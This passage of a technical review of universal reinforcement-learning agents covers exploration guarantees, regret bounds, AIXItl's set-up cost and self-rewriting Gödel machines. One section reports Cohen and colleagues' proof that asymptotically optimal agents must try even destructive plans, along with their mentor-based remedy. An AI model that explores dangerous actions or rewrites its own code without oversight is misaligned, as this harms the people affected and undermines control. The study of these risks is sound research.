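where η is a constant. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward, like AIXI. An m-step expedition may have begun in any of the last m cycles, counting the present one, so the caps for length m add up to 1/(m(m+1)). Over all lengths they add up to 1.

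To complete an m-step expedition, Inq must choose it by chance m times in a row. For m = 10, the probability of choosing a particular expedition is at most 1/1,100 per cycle. The chance of completing it is therefore at most about 4 × 10⁻³¹, unless other expeditions or the search for reward happen to require the same actions. The authors concede that this may seem inefficient, but the value of an agent locked into long expeditions would collapse infinitely often.

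The proof relies on on-policy convergence, which also holds for AIXI and means that an agent's predictions about the consequences of its own policy become accurate. Inq's policy gives every informative expedition some probability, so its predictions become accurate for any course of action within its horizon. As less remains to be learnt, the probability of exploring tends to zero and Inq's value approaches the optimum.

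The theorem requires a horizon that stays bounded, as it does under geometric discounting, and initial weights with finite entropy. Making the weights fall slightly faster with complexity than AIXI's do gives them finite entropy.

### Whether a computer can run them

The environment that predicts the agent shows that no ordinary program can be weakly optimal in all computable environments. BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq are incomputable for this class because they need exact weights for every environment in it. The agent with random bursts is incomputable for this class because no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else. For smaller classes, such as deterministic finite Markov decision processes with rational rewards, an ordinary program with a source of random bits can run this agent.

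Leike also describes a weakly optimal agent that is limit computable, meaning that a program can find each of its actions by making guesses that eventually settle on the right one. But a machine that must act within a fixed time may act on a guess that is still wrong, and the theorem doesn't cover such a machine.

Leike sees the same kind of approximation as an alternative to AIXItl, which he considers "needlessly complicated". A program could improve its guesses about AIXI until its time runs out and then act. With more time, this approximation converges to AIXI, whereas AIXItl need not. He also constructs a universal machine for which AIXItl's list of programs stays empty whatever its limits. The list stays empty because a proof of VA(p) for any program p would imply that a certain other program never halts, which the formal system can't prove.

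### Trying everything, including destruction

Cohen and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that asymptotic optimality is a dangerous goal. They call an event accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring and a fixed computable plan of k steps, started in that situation, would cause the event with probability at least ε each time. They prove that if an agent is strongly optimal and the true environment contains no "heaven", then with probability 1 every event either happens or stops being accessible.

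If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation. It would be harmless in a chess program, but an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act. The paper compares such an agent to a hospital patient who is not allowed a pen.

The proof first shows that the agent must try every computable plan infinitely often. Suppose it carried out a plan n times in a recurring situation and never again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but gives the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. The agent would miss this reward every time the situation recurred, so it would not be strongly optimal there. It must therefore try again, whatever n is. If each attempt destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε, its chance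 of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1/1,000 and 10,000 attempts, this is about 0.005 per cent.

The "No Heaven" assumption rules out environments where the agent's value approaches the maximum of 1. An agent that already received nearly the maximum reward forever would have no reason to try anything else. The authors say the assumption makes no difference for Thompson sampling, BayesExp or Inq, which keep exploring even in such environments. The authors also prove a similar theorem for weakly optimal agents, about situations that make up a lasting share of all cycles.

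The theorem has no time limit, so a machine with a finite life may well do useful work and never attempt the fatal plan. Still, the argument seems decisive against asymptotic optimality as a design goal in dangerous environments, because the danger follows from the definition, whatever method of exploring the machine uses.

This makes AIXI's tendency to stop exploring look more sensible. In the paper's example, one action always earns 0.5. The other earns 0 until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on, with an initial 50 per cent chance that this cycle never comes. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt in cycle 100, the chance that the second action will never earn a reward is 102/103. Trying it again then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from never trying it again.

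As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee usually maximises its expected reward, but it sometimes lets the mentor choose the action, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and stops handing over control. This result requires that Mentee's horizon stay bounded and that it initially give some weight to the true environment and the mentor's policy. The mentor doesn't need to be an expert. In a simple test environment with irreversible mistakes, Mentee outperformed both a weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and the proof doesn't rule out harm from Mentee's own reward-seeking actions while it still knows little.

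### How long learning takes

None of these guarantees includes a time by which the agent will be nearly optimal. Leike says that concrete rates are impossible in general environments. OnlyOne is an example of why, since for any deadline, some version of it has too many codes to try in time. An environment can also stay the same for 10¹⁰⁰ cycles and then change.

Results about learning speed therefore need restrictions, such as recoverability, which means that the agent can make up for its mistakes. In recoverable environments, it makes sense to measure regret, which is the reward an informed agent would have earned from the start minus the reward the learning agent earned. Leike proves that asymptotic optimality and recoverability together make regret sublinear, so the average regret per cycle tends to zero. Thompson sampling achieves this. HeavenHell isn't recoverable, and the regret there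 can equal the whole possible reward.

Sublinear regret can be enormous. A regret of m/ln(ln m) after m cycles is sublinear, but after 10¹⁰⁰ cycles the agent would still have lost 18 per cent of the reward.

Actual rates exist for finite Markov decision processes. Leike cites a bound by Peter Auer and colleagues from 2009 for the ergodic case. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret after t cycles is at most

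d · S · √(A · t),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and d the average number of steps needed to get between the two states that are furthest apart. With S = 10, A = 2 and d = 10, this is about 14 per cent of the maximum reward after a million cycles and 1.4 per cent after 100 million.

Sample complexity is another measure of speed. It is the number of cycles in which an agent may fall short of the best value by more than ε, with a permitted failure probability of δ. For Markov decision processes with geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2012 that this number is at most about

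T · log(1/δ) / (ε² (1 − γ)³),

where T is the number of possible transitions between states. Halving ε quadruples the bound. If ε stays the same, changing γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 1,000.

In 2013, Lattimore, Hutter and Peter Sunehag dropped the Markov assumption and required only a finite class of N environments. With high probability, their agent is nearly optimal in all but about N · (log N)² cycles, ignoring factors that depend on accuracy and horizon. For N = 1,000, this is about 48,000 cycles. A class with one environment for every program of up to 40 bits would have about 2 × 10¹² members, which raises the bound to more than 10¹⁵ cycles.

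### Self-AIXI and AIQI

All the agents so far plan ahead. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead learns to predict its own behaviour as well as its environment. For each possible action, it estimates the reward it would earn if it then continued to act as it predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Kim and Lee agree with Cole Wyeth that the original proof of its optimality relies on unjustified assumptions. They add a small, constant probability τ of acting at random and prove that Self-AIXI's value then eventually stays within ε of the optimum, where ε depends on τ.

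The agent AIQI has no model of its environment. For each possible action, it predicts the discounted reward of the next H cycles directly from its history. It takes the action with the highest prediction, or a random one with probability τ. Since the true reward sum is known only H cycles later, AIQI uses N separate predictors that take turns, and each receives a completed sum every N cycles.

AIQI's value also eventually stays within ε of the optimum, with probability 1. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the theorem's conditions allow H = 917, N = 1,307, at least 10,000 possible values for the rounded reward sum, and one random action in 10,000. If the agent has two actions to choose from, the proof then requires the predictors' error to fall below about 10⁻¹⁶⁸². AIQI may well act sensibly long before the error is that small, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

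The theorem also assumes that AIQI's predictors give some weight to the true distribution of its future rewards, a condition Kim and Lee call a "grain of truth". This is demanding because those rewards depend on AIQI's own later actions, which depend on its predictions. A known solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Leike showed that such an oracle can be limit computable, but this doesn't make the ideal AIQI an ordinary program.

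AIQI never stops taking random actions, so it carries out every short plan infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. The argument about destruction therefore applies to it even without the "No Heaven" assumption.

AIQI can also go wrong when it learns from another agent's history. Kim and Lee construct a task where repeating action 1 to the end of an episode earns a reward of 1. Starting with action 1 and then deviating earns nothing, and starting with any other action earns a small reward. If the recorded agent usually deviated after starting with action 1, AIQI concludes that action 1 is a bad start and avoids it. AIXI's method avoids this problem because it can plan to continue with action 1.

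Kim and Lee tested a computable version, AIQI-CTW. Its predictor, context tree weighting, quickly combines many models that use different numbers of past symbols. They compared AIQI-CTW with MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that uses the same predictor as a model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures. The tasks were rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, a simplified form of poker and a 4 × 4 grid with a goal. AIQI-CTW earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time on all three tasks, with eight runs per task.

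AIQI-CTW decides faster because it doesn't plan, so it could run for 100,000 cycles, while MC-AIXI-CTW ran for 10,000. Kim and Lee also reduced the number of simulated futures on the grid to save time, and they note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation. They set N equal to H, although the proof requires a larger N. The experiments therefore compare the two programs with limited computation but do not test the theorem.

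## Counting the set-up phase in a utility function

The guarantees for exploring agents don't count the reward an agent loses while it learns. AIXItl starts losing reward even earlier, because it takes no action until its set-up phase ends. Schmidhuber used this delay to argue that an asymptotically optimal program may be easy to improve on. How much the delay matters depends on the utility function and how one measures time.

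### The lever

Schmidhuber makes this argument when he asks how hard it is for a Gödel machine to prove that a rewrite would help. He writes that such a proof may be easy to find even if the machine starts with AIXItl. The set-up time that O-notation leaves out lowers the machine's utility, because the machine gets no reward until the set-up is finished. In his example, the machine gets the most reward by repeating a simple action forever, such as pressing a lever, so it should interrupt the set-up and start pressing.

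He gives no numbers, but suppose pressing the lever gives a reward of 1 per step, the machine lives for T steps, and the set-up takes T₀ steps. A machine that presses the lever from the first step earns T. AIXItl earns nothing during the set-up and at most 1 per step afterwards, so it earns at most T − T₀, or nothing if T₀ exceeds T.

The example works only if the machine has a finite life or discounts the future. Schmidhuber describes the presses as "never-ending", but if the machine lived forever and didn't discount, both sums would be infinite and neither would be larger.

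T − T₀ is also a generous estimate for AIXItl, which may need about 1.1 seconds for every action in the earlier example with l = 40 and 10¹⁸ steps per second. If the lever rewards at most one press per second, AIXItl collects about 91 per cent of the reward available after the set-up. If it rewards a press in every hardware step, AIXItl collects only about one reward in 10¹⁸, a far greater loss than that from a set-up of a few months. The following comparisons nevertheless assume that AIXItl presses at the full rate after its set-up.

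### Five ways to score the delay

On the earlier estimates, the set-up takes 67 days for proofs of up to 70 bits and 245 years for proofs of up to 80 bits. Suppose the machine lives for 100 years. The table compares both set-ups with pressing at once under five criteria, two of which use discounts:

- The geometric discount halves the weight of a reward for every year of delay.
- The power-law discount gives day k the weight 1/(k(k+1)).

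Limiting average reward and asymptotic value optimality make sense only for an unlimited life, so those two rows assume that the machine and the lever last forever.

| Criterion | Press at once | Set-up of 67 days, then press | Set-up of 245 years, then press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite sum | 100% | 99.8% | 0 |
| Geometric discount | 100% | 88% | 0 |
| Power-law discount | 100% | 1.5% | 0 |
| Limiting average reward | 100% | 100% | 100% |
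| Asymptotic value optimality | yes | yes | yes |

The finite sum weights all days equally, so losing 67 of them hardly matters, and it makes no difference whether the machine loses them at the beginning or the end of its life. Under the geometric discount, the first year has half the total weight, so losing the same 67 days at the start reduces utility much more.

Under the power law, an agent that is one day old has a horizon of about one day, and the first 67 days carry more than 98 per cent of the total weight. This may seem surprising, because the agent looks further ahead as it ages. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, finds such discounts appealing for that reason, and because nobody has to choose a fixed horizon. He compares the agent with people, who at age k usually don't plan for more than about the next k years.

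The length of a cycle therefore matters. With cycles of one second instead of one day, a 67-day set-up would leave only about one six-millionth of the value. If the machine started with its counter at day 3,650, as if it were already ten years old, the same set-up would lose only about 2 per cent of the value. A power law removes the need to choose a horizon, but somebody still has to choose the agent's starting age.

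The last column has zeros because the machine stops running after 100 years. If it ran forever, a 245-year set-up would leave about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁴ of the value under the geometric discount and about 1/90,000 under the power law.

### Why the limits hide the delay

If the machine lives forever, its average reward after m steps is (m − T₀)/m, which tends to 1 for any finite T₀. After a set-up of 245 years, the average reaches 0.99 when the machine is 24,500 years old. Hutter pointed out this weakness when he considered average reward as a goal for AIXI. He noted that an agent can follow any policy for the first k cycles, then switch to the best one and still achieve the best long-run average, "since changing a finite number of terms does not affect an infinite average".

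Asymptotic value optimality has the same weakness because it compares only the rewards still to come. Once AIXItl starts pressing the lever, the difference between its value and the best attainable value stays at zero. Discounting doesn't change this, because the definition divides each value by the discount weight that remains. Under the power law, a machine that begins to press after 67 days has lost almost all of its original value, but its normalized value is at the maximum of 1 from that day on.

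Hutter proved that if the average reward over cycles 1 to m has a limit as m grows, and the normalised discounted reward from cycle k onwards has a limit as k grows, then the two limits are equal. This holds in every environment and for every discount whose weights never increase and have a finite sum.

One of the limits may not exist. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average tends to ½, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted value keeps switching between about 0.53 and 0.47. In the lever example, both limits exist and equal 1, with or without a set-up. The geometric discount in the table penalises the set-up only because it measures value from the machine's first day.

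If utility depends only on performance in the limit, no set-up phase is too long. A designer could always increase the maximum proof length by another bit, because longer proofs may admit better programs and the extra delay doesn't reduce utility. The machine could then prepare forever and earn no reward, like the agent in Hutter's holiday example, which works forever and never rests.

### When preparation pays

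The lever is an extreme case because preparation can't improve on the simple policy. More generally, suppose that a simple policy earns r₀ per step from the start, and a prepared policy earns r₁ per step after a set-up of T₀ steps. Neither Hutter nor Schmidhuber states a rule for this case, but one follows directly from the sum of rewards. The machine should start at once if

r₀ · T > r₁ · (T − T₀), which means T₀/T > 1 − r₀/r₁.

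The left side of the second inequality is the share of the machine's life spent preparing. The right side is the share of the prepared policy's income that the simple policy does not earn. For the lever, r₀ equals r₁, so the right side is zero and any set-up phase is too long.

Suppose now that the simple policy is half as good as the prepared one and the set-up takes 67 days. The set-up takes up 0.18 per cent of a 100-year life, far below the threshold of 50 per cent. With r₁ = 1 per year, preparing earns 99.8 and starting at once earns 50. A robot that lives for only 100 days would spend 67 per cent of its life on the same set-up. With r₁ = 1 per day, it earns 33 by preparing and 50 by starting at once. A set-up of 245 years is never worthwhile in a 100-year life, however good the prepared policy is.

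Schmidhuber mentions that a Gödel machine with a known lifetime of 100 years might prove that it should spend 10 of those years building faster hardware. By the rule above, this is worthwhile if the hardware increases the machine's yearly reward by more than about 11 per cent.

Under geometric discounting and an unlimited lifetime, preparation is worthwhile if r₁/r₀ exceeds 2^(T₀/h), where h is the half-life of the discount. With a half-life of one year, doubling the income justifies a year of preparation, while multiplying it by a thousand justifies only about ten years.

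The rule also helps to compare additive and multiplicative constants. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, writes that additive constants are generally preferable, though both kinds can make a method impractical. Suppose the reward is proportional to the number of actions the machine completes in its lifetime T. A program that is c times slower than necessary then earns T/c, and one with a set-up phase of length T₀ earns T − T₀. The program with the set-up phase earns more as long as T₀/T is below 1 − 1/c. If c is 2⁴⁰, the set-up may take up all but about a trillionth of the machine's life before the slow program becomes better.

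#### An uncertain lifetime

If the machine doesn't know how long it will last, the prepared policy's expected reward is r₁ times the expected time left after the set-up. Suppose the machine has the same small chance of breaking down every day and lasts 100 years on average. It has an 8.6 per cent chance of surviving the 245-year set-up, and if it does, it will last another 100 years on average. The prepared policy therefore earns an average of 8.6 years of reward, so the set-up is worthwhile if r₁ is more than about 12 times r₀.

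Uncertainty about the machine's lifespan favours preparation here, because the machine gains a lot if its life is very long and can lose no more than the simple policy's reward if its life is short. But Schmidhuber also allows utility functions based on the worst case, which would require the machine to judge the set-up by the shortest life it might have.

#### Stopping halfway

The time a machine has already spent on its set-up should not affect its decision whether to continue, because it has lost that time either way. After t steps, T₀ − t steps of set-up and T − t steps of life remain. The machine should therefore stop the set-up early only if (T₀ − t)/(T − t) exceeds 1 − r₀/r₁.

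Suppose the set-up takes 60 years of a 100-year life and doubles the income. The machine should not begin, because the set-up would take 60 per cent of its life and the threshold is 50 per cent. If it has already spent 20 years preparing, it needs 40 of its remaining 80 years to finish, so finishing and abandoning the set-up are equally good. After that, it should finish. The machine can reach this different decision without changing its preferences. Under the discounting that Leike describes as time consistent, it gives the reward in a particular cycle the same weight, whatever the present cycle is.

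#### Pressing while preparing

AIXItl doesn't act during its set-up, but a machine could run a simple policy alongside it. Whether this helps depends on what limits the reward. If the machine can press the lever for one reward in every hardware step, it loses one reward for each step spent on the set-up. If it pressed half of the time, the set-up would take twice as long, and the total loss would still be T₀.

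But if the lever gives a reward only once per second, a fast computer can press it with a negligible share of its steps and continue the set-up in between, so the loss almost disappears. The lever argument is therefore strongest when acting and computing compete for the same steps. Schmidhuber gives a similar example, in which the machine earns reward by repeating one action as quickly as possible. He suggests that it may then delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

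### Cycles and hardware steps

The set-up doesn't reduce the reward by Hutter's own measure, because he places the instruction "Start first cycle" after the search for proofs and adds up rewards from cycle 1 onwards. In m cycles with the lever, AIXItl can earn a total reward of m, just like a machine that starts pressing at once. Hutter considers the separation of learning from computing time one of his key insights, and he reports computing time separately.

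Schmidhuber's utility function uses hardware time, so his example assumes that the lever is available while the machine computes and that the set-up doesn't postpone the end of the machine's life. These assumptions don't always hold. In a game of chess without a clock, the opponent may wait for the first move. If the program can play unlimited games, it loses nothing by the set-up. If someone will switch it off after 100 years, the set-up leaves time for fewer games. In a tournament, it loses the first game because its time runs out.

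For a self-improving machine, hardware time is the better choice because the machine has to decide how to use its own computing time. If it counted only cycles, the time it spent computing would not affect its utility. Replacing a slow program with a faster one that chooses the same actions would not raise its utility, so a Gödel machine could never prove such a rewrite useful.

On the hardware clock, the loss can also be much larger than T₀. Schmidhuber describes a robot that needs at least one litre of petrol per hour and dies when its tank is empty. With 50 litres in the tank, it can survive for at most 50 hours without refuelling. A 67-day set-up takes about 1,600 hours, so the robot would die with 3 per cent of it done. It would lose the rest of its life, which might have lasted up to 100 years.

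Hutter sees a similar danger in learning. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty, and then have no time to learn that it should have recharged. He concludes that such a robot can't start from scratch and needs some built-in abilities to survive. The same reasoning applies to the set-up phase, when even an agent that could learn quickly can't begin learning.

### Sharing one set-up

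Machines can share one set-up, since the same list of programs works for all of them. Suppose 1,000 machines each run for 100 years. One spends 67 days on the set-up while the rest follow the simple policy, and then all of them switch to the prepared policy. Together they lose only the reward that one machine would have earned in those 67 days. The set-up is worthwhile if the prepared policy is better than the simple one by more than about two parts in a million.

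Sharing the result doesn't shorten the set-up. If one machine works alone on a set-up of 245 years, all 1,000 machines will stop working before it finishes. But the machines can divide the work, because they can check each string independently to see whether it is a proof. Working together, the 1,000 machines could complete this set-up in about 90 days. For proofs of 100 bits, they would still need about 400,000 years.

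Using the list for many tasks has the same effect as a longer life. T in the break-even rule is then the total time the machine spends on all these tasks, including the set-up.

Schmidhuber's utility function counts only the machine's own rewards. A machine that maximises it has no reason to prepare a list of programs for other machines, so it would abandon the set-up if a simple policy earned more. The people who build the machines may care about the total reward and could run the set-up before switching any of them on. In the lever example, even this would waste computing time, because no list of programs can improve on pressing the lever at once.

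### A faster machine instead of more time

One can ask how much faster the hardware would have to be to make up for a constant overhead, instead of ignoring the overhead. Russell and Subramanian took this approach in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They judge a program by the utility it achieves when a particular machine runs it, in an environment that keeps changing while the program computes. They call a program bounded-optimal if no other program achieves a higher expected utility on that machine.

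They contrast this with programs that make the right choice eventually. A chess program that always finds the best move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long would lose on time. But some program must have the best expected results on a given computer under tournament rules, though perhaps nobody knows which one.

In simple cases, Russell and Subramanian can construct a bounded-optimal agent. Suppose the agent can choose among decision procedures, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from the action it recommends. With a fixed deadline, the agent should run the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each step of delay reduces the reward by c, it should run the one that maximises quality − c · running time. When the deadline is uncertain, running a sequence of procedures may be better than running one. In a simulated mail sorter where the next letter could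 arrive at any time, an optimised sequence of neural networks performed about 7 per cent better than the best single network.

Finding a bounded-optimal program is usually much harder, so they also define a weaker property called asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V*(p, M, n) be the lowest value that program p achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival p′ and every n above n₀,

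V*(p, kM, n) ≥ V*(p′, M, n),

where kM is the same machine made k times faster. The rival runs on the original machine, and the same k has to work against all rivals. Russell and Subramanian speed up the machine rather than give the program more time because the programs they have in mind decide for themselves how long to compute. If the program simply ran k times longer, it would act later and its action might be worth less.

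Ordinary asymptotic optimality in running time is provably a special case. It corresponds to tasks where the reward for a correct answer is positive and decreases with the time the program takes.

Their main theorems describe a single program that works for many deadlines and time costs. It runs a series of programs, each asymptotically bounded-optimal for a fixed deadline, and the deadline doubles from one program to the next. If a rival acts at time t, the shortest deadline in the series that is at least t is less than 2t, so all the programs up to that point take less than 4t together. On a machine four times faster, they finish by time t. If the individual programs themselves need faster machines, the combined program needs a speedup of 4 times the largest of theirs. It also needs a signal when the deadline arrives, or a target quality at which it can stop.

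In their example, the available procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time within ten seconds, the best sequence has an expected value of 0.25. The universal program runs the 2-second procedure twice and then the 7-second one. On a machine four times faster, it finishes all three runs after 2.75 seconds and has an expected value of about 0.55.

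Russell and Subramanian's definition has consequences for a single set-up phase at the start of an agent's life, though they don't discuss one. The first case is a program that has to solve one problem of size n. It takes a million steps to set up and n steps to find the answer, while its best rival takes just n steps. For every n above a million, a machine twice as fast makes up for the set-up, so the constant is absorbed into the threshold n₀, as it is in O-notation.

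With a lever that gives a reward once per second, a large n₀ doesn't help, because the rival receives a reward in the first second of every such environment, however complex. To match the rival's total, AIXItl would have to finish its set-up within that first second. If the set-up takes 67 days, the machine would have to be about 5.8 million times faster, and if it takes 245 years, about 7.7 billion times faster. If the lever gave reward continuously, no finite speed would be enough, since even a short set-up would lose some reward.

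Speed alone would not establish that AIXItl is asymptotically bounded-optimal, because Hutter's theorem compares programs by the rewards they claim, not the rewards they earn. Russell and Subramanian also add a condition that O-notation lacks, since they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program for a nontrivial task "unless k were enormous".

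## The Gödel machine with AIXItl as its first program

A Gödel machine runs its first program, which may be AIXItl, while searching for a proof that a different program would be better. When it finds such a proof, it switches. When time is measured on the hardware clock, a machine that starts with AIXItl may do best to interrupt it, but AIXItl itself has no instruction for abandoning its own set-up.

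### The initial code

The machine's state s is a bit string containing everything in storage, including inputs, outputs, a clock and the software p. Schmidhuber writes p(1) for the initial software, which has two parts. The problem solver e(1) interacts with the environment and can be any program that chooses actions. The proof searcher looks for useful rewrites of p. The two parts share the computer's time, and a rewrite may change their shares.

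The searcher reasons from axioms stored in p(1):

- Hardware axioms state how each operation changes the state.
- Reward axioms state which inputs count as reward and what computations and actions cost.
- Environment axioms limit how the environment may react. They can be as weak as "some computable probability distribution" or as strong as a complete prediction.
- Initial state axioms give the contents of storage at step 1, including the code of p(1).
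- Utility axioms define u.

Standard axioms of arithmetic, probability and string manipulation complete the list. The axioms describe the code that contains them. Schmidhuber answers the possible objection that this is circular by arguing that software can include a program that prints all of that software, so a complete self-description is possible.

The searcher tests programs called proof techniques, which build a proof line by line. One instruction adds an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. Neither can add an invalid line, so the machine doesn't have to verify the finished proof. A third instruction records the current contents of part of storage as a line of the proof, labelled with the time. A proof can therefore use what the machine has observed or already computed. This is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what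 it prints.

### The target theorem and the switch

A proof technique can also write a program called switchprog, which may replace any part of p. The technique then tries to prove the target theorem:

u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 0).

The switchbit is a bit that starts at 0. If it is 1 at time t₁, control passes to switchprog. Otherwise the machine continues with p, which includes e(1) and the proof search.

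The time t₁ has to lie slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. When a proof technique calls for a check, the machine

1. tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of the target theorem,
2. tests whether enough time remains to set the switchbit before t₁, and goes back to searching if not,
3. sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and starts switchprog.

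No other instruction can set the switchbit or start switchprog. Once running, switchprog can overwrite everything except storage reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the inputs. It may change a single routine and return control to the old searcher, or delete the searcher.

Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >. The machine then makes any change it can prove will not reduce utility. In his example, a robot finds its fridge empty at 8 pm, and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that setting off now is at least as good as carrying on. The rewrite sends it to the shop and leaves the details for later. He expects limited rewrites like this one will often be easier to justify than total ones.

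### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies to any formalisable utility function and assumes consistent axioms. By the theorem, whenever the machine switches, starting switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

The proof uses the fact that the search continues if the switchbit stays at 0. The right-hand side of the target theorem therefore already includes every rewrite the searcher might find later and the reward it would bring. If waiting were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not prove it.

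Suppose a machine has 100 years left and earns 1 per year. It could switch to a program that earns 5 per year and does no further searching, for a total of 500. If the present searcher would find a program that earns 10 per year after 20 years, waiting would earn 20 + 800 = 820, so the target theorem is false. If the search would take 70 years, waiting would earn only 70 + 300 = 370, so the machine switches to the program that earns 5 per year, although one that earns 10 exists.

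"Globally optimal" therefore means better than continuing the present search, and the theorem is little more than a restatement of the target theorem. It does not compare switchprog with programs that the searcher would never propose, or with what another searcher would have found by now. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the result is relative to the axioms and the initial search strategy. The theorem also does not specify when the first rewrite will happen, and it holds even for a machine that never finds a proof and so never switches.

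The assumption of consistency is too weak, since consistent axioms can still be false. For example, the axioms might include the claim that a lever always gives a reward, when the real lever will break after a year. No contradiction follows from this claim, but the machine might use it to prove that a ruinous rewrite is worth making. The theorem needs axioms that are true of the machine's hardware and environment.

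### Interrupting AIXItl

If e(1) is AIXItl, the machine runs two proof searches. AIXItl looks for policies that provably never overestimate their own value, while the Gödel machine's own searcher looks for a rewrite that provably raises u. Sotala, Fabiano and Alex_Altair write in *Gödel Machine* that the machine could start with AIXI. However, no computer can run AIXI, and Schmidhuber's paper names AIXItl, the computable version.

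Schmidhuber says the lever example permits a short proof, but he doesn't write it out. It could go as follows: each press gives a reward of 1, no step can give more than 1, and switchprog needs d steps after t₁ before it can press the lever at every step.

1. If the switchbit is 1, the hardware axioms and the code of switchprog imply that the machine loses the reward of only d steps. Its utility is T − t₁ − d.
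2. If the switchbit is 0, AIXItl continues its set-up. The proof technique can read how many strings AIXItl has checked and show that far more than d steps of set-up remain.
3. Only another switchprog could press the lever before then. The machine would first have to check another proof and then start that program. If the present switchprog is about as quick as any program can be, this takes more than d steps.
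4. No later program can make up for the lost steps, because none can earn more than 1 per step. The utility of waiting is therefore at most T − t₁ − d − 1.
5. This is less than the utility in line 1, which proves the target theorem.

With a million steps left and d = 100, switching earns 999,900 and waiting at most 999,899. Schmidhuber points out that a proof technique only needs to determine which utility is higher, so the proof doesn't have to establish what AIXItl would eventually earn or which programs the searcher would find. It doesn't need the value of T either, because switching earns at least 1 more than waiting if the machine lives long enough to press the lever, and otherwise both earn nothing.

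This proof uses several axioms that AIXItl does not have: the lever always gives the maximum reward, it is available while the machine computes, waiting can't prolong the machine's life, and the lever never wears out. If the lever broke after a million presses, a machine with plenty of time could start later and lose nothing. The reward cap of 1 is not an additional axiom, because Hutter also assumes a maximum reward.

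So the Gödel machine outperforms AIXItl partly because it has more information. A designer who can write down these axioms could also write a program that presses the lever, without AIXItl or a proof search. Schmidhuber acknowledges that such a proof is easier to find if the axioms go beyond AIXItl's assumptions.

### With only AIXItl's assumptions

If the environment axioms instead contain only AIXI's mixture ξ of all computable environments, the target theorem is much harder to prove, because it needs an upper bound on the utility of staying as well as a lower bound on the utility of switching. AIXItl's candidates only have to prove lower bounds, which can leave out most worlds, whereas an upper bound has to cover every world, including those where waiting is best.

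Such worlds exist because the machine always has some output, even during the set-up. In Schmidhuber's design, the output is 0 by default. Some programs in the mixture reward this output and respond to any other output with permanent punishment. Under a dogmatic prior for doing nothing, completing the set-up while outputting only 0 could be better than acting. The machine can no longer use the cap on rewards to choose between the two, because it can't prove that any particular action earns the maximum.

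Some improvements don't depend on the environment. Suppose the environment waits for each action, as in Hutter's model, but the machine's life still ends at hardware step T. A faster program that always chooses the same actions as AIXItl would receive the same rewards and have time for more cycles. Since rewards are never negative, it would do at least as well in every environment, if one ignores later rewrites.

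AIXItl's set-up leaves room for such improvements. It checks all strings of length l_P, although most of them cannot be proofs. Suppose each symbol takes 8 bits but the formal language uses only 64 different symbols. A 96-bit proof then has 12 symbols, so only 64¹² = 2⁷² of the 2⁹⁶ strings need checking. Skipping the rest gives the same list of programs about 17 million times faster. On a computer with 10¹⁸ steps per second, by the same estimate as before, this reduces the set-up time from about 23 million years to 1.4 years. Proofs this short would probably still yield no useful policies, but the same method gives an even larger speedup for longer ones.

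### AIXItl as a fallback

In the lever example, the machine discards AIXItl before AIXItl takes any action. The machine would have found the proof sooner with an empty e(1), because AIXItl uses part of the computing time. AIXItl matters only if the searcher finds no proof. Then the set-up continues, more slowly than if AIXItl ran alone, and Hutter's guarantee applies once the set-up is complete.

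AIXItl is a poor fallback for a machine with a short life because it earns no reward during its set-up, when the machine may most need a fallback. An ordinary learning algorithm could earn some reward while the search continues, and Schmidhuber explicitly allows less general programs like this as e(1).

Proof techniques can read any part of storage, including AIXItl's list of programs with a proof of VA, so a rewrite could stop the set-up early and start acting with the programs found so far. To justify this rewrite, the searcher would again need an upper bound on the value of continuing the set-up.

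### How it differs from Hsearch and AIXItl

Schmidhuber lists four differences between the Gödel machine and Hutter's two algorithms:

- Hsearch and AIXItl have fixed theorem provers, so they can never reduce their constant slowdowns, which he puts at typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine can rewrite its prover.
- Hutter's guarantees depend on a clever division of time among fixed processes. The global optimality theorem depends on having no unmodifiable software, so that even the proof searcher is open to inspection and change.
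- Hsearch looks for programs that are provably correct for every input, even if only one input matters. A Gödel machine only has to prove what is relevant to its utility.
- Hsearch can't maximise reward. AIXItl can, but a Gödel machine also accepts other utility functions, such as reward in the worst case, and it doesn't need an enumerable class of environments.

AIXItl also requires unnecessary proofs, because VA(p) covers every possible history. The machine in the lever example, by contrast, only has to compare two futures that start from its present state.

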